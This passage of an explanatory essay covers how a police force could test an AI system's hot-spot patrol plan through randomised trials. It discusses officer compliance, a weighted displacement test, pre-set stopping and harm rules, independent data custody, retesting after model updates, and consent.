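In Pittsburgh, officers delivered 35.5 of the 45 planned patrol minutes a day. Treated hot spots got 12.9 patrols a week, but control hot spots got 1.9 because officers sometimes chose to patrol them. The Los Angeles trial logged the minutes officers spent in each cell but kept no detailed record of what they did. Bedfordshire's researchers tracked officers by GPS and counted the arrests they initiated. Philadelphia's researchers sent observers who noted what officers were doing every 15 minutes, which gives more detail but costs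 too much to do on every shift.

The main analysis should compare groups as randomised, including the days when officers ignored the plan. Comparing only the days when they followed it would over-represent quiet days, when officers had time to do so. Poor compliance makes effects harder to detect. If a plan would cut crime by 16% but officers follow it half the time, the expected fall is about 8%, and the trial must record roughly four times as many crimes to detect it as it would with full compliance.

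Wheeler and Ratcliffe (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, propose a statistic that accounts for displacement by including the surrounding areas. An analyst subtracts the change at control places from the change at treated places, does the same for their surroundings, and adds the two results. Suppose crime falls from 100 to 80 at treated places and from 100 to 95 at control places, a relative drop of 15 crimes. Around the treated places it rises from 200 to 206, and around the control places it falls from 200 to 198, a relative rise of eight. The net change is seven fewer crimes. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of all eight counts, or about 34, so an analyst couldn't tell from this trial whether crime fell, rose or moved.

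### Deciding in advance when to stop

Before the trial starts, the chief should publish the main outcome, the length of the trial and the rules for acting on the result. For instance, the force could adopt the AI system's plan if the 95% interval for the change in serious violence contains only reductions, and reject it if the interval rules out a fall of 5% or more. Many trials will end between these two results, so the rules should cover that case too. A sensible rule would be to keep the cheaper plan that stays within the limits.

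The test needs separate thresholds for harm. The chief has already capped stops at last year's number and set a limit on any fall in trust, though surveys may be too small to test the trust limit quickly. The force can check stops every week and suspend the plan as soon as they exceed the cap. It shouldn't wait for statistical significance, because the cap applies to the number of stops, which it can count, rather than to an effect it has to estimate.

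Violent crime needs a higher threshold because its monthly count fluctuates. The 20 cells average about 11 serious violent crimes a month. If crimes occur independently, chance alone would produce 22 or more in about 0.3% of months. A count that high is a good reason to pause and investigate, even though violence may also have risen in the rest of the city.

Stopping early for success is riskier. If analysts test the results five times during a trial and stop at the first test that is significant at the 5% level, a useless plan has about a 14% chance of appearing to work. They can avoid this by testing once at the end or by requiring much stronger evidence at earlier checks, such as p < 0.001. Interim results should go to a small independent group, not to the vendor or the commanders running the patrols.

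An independent body, such as a university, should also hold the data. This would make it harder to drop days with unfavorable results or change the main outcome, which matters most when some of the researchers have a stake in the software, as in Los Angeles. The vendor needs the information that goes into its software, but not control over the results.

The data from Philadelphia's trial are in a US criminal justice archive. Researchers who want the restricted files must sign an agreement and get ethics approval or an exemption, which protects sensitive details and still lets outsiders check the analysis. But the archive didn't release the data until 2025, nine years after the trial ended, and a police force deciding whether to renew a contract would need an independent check within months.

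### After adoption

A plan that works in its first year may stop working when offenders learn the pattern or officers get bored. The vendor may also replace the model, in which case last year's trial tested a different model from the one now in use. The force should rerun the silent test after each major update and compare the new advice with the old.

The department could also keep using its previous method in a randomly chosen tenth of the two-week blocks. This would continue the comparison with little extra effort, although with so few control blocks the department could detect only large changes. Every future replay would also have some records of both methods, with a known probability that each method was assigned to a block.

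### Cost, delay and consent

Some field trials are expensive, especially if they need dedicated cars and observers. Chenevoy writes that randomised trials are often impractical for police, for logistical and ethical reasons. But in Pittsburgh, officers did the patrols when they weren't answering calls. Fitzpatrick and colleagues put the cost of the patrols at under $300,000 and the cost of the crimes avoided at $3.4 million, though the second figure is very uncertain because it depends on only 24 fewer crimes. Randomising two plans that use the same officers should cost less, and most of that cost would be for analysis and record keeping. A small force with 68 control crimes a year, however, would waste money by running its own trial to measure a modest effect on violence.

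Delaying an AI system's plan in some areas is a more serious concern if the plan would prevent stabbings, but until someone tests it, the plan could just as well move officers away from the places that need them most. If the trial switches the plan between areas, none has to wait until the end to get it. A force can also introduce a plan gradually, as Pittsburgh did by starting in one zone and then adding the other five. If the force chooses the order at random, the areas still waiting can serve as controls.

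Residents can't opt out of a trial on their street, so individual consent is impossible. But they can't opt out of ordinary patrol decisions either, and moving a few visible patrols between similar streets adds little risk. The force can announce the trial, publish its rules and have an ethics committee review it without revealing which streets officers will visit each day.

This reply doesn't work for the AI system's original plan, because frequent stops probably harm some of the people stopped. Randomly increasing stops would impose that harm on people who never agreed to take part. The chief should remove the extra stops from the plan before testing it, and vary only where, when and for how long officers patrol.
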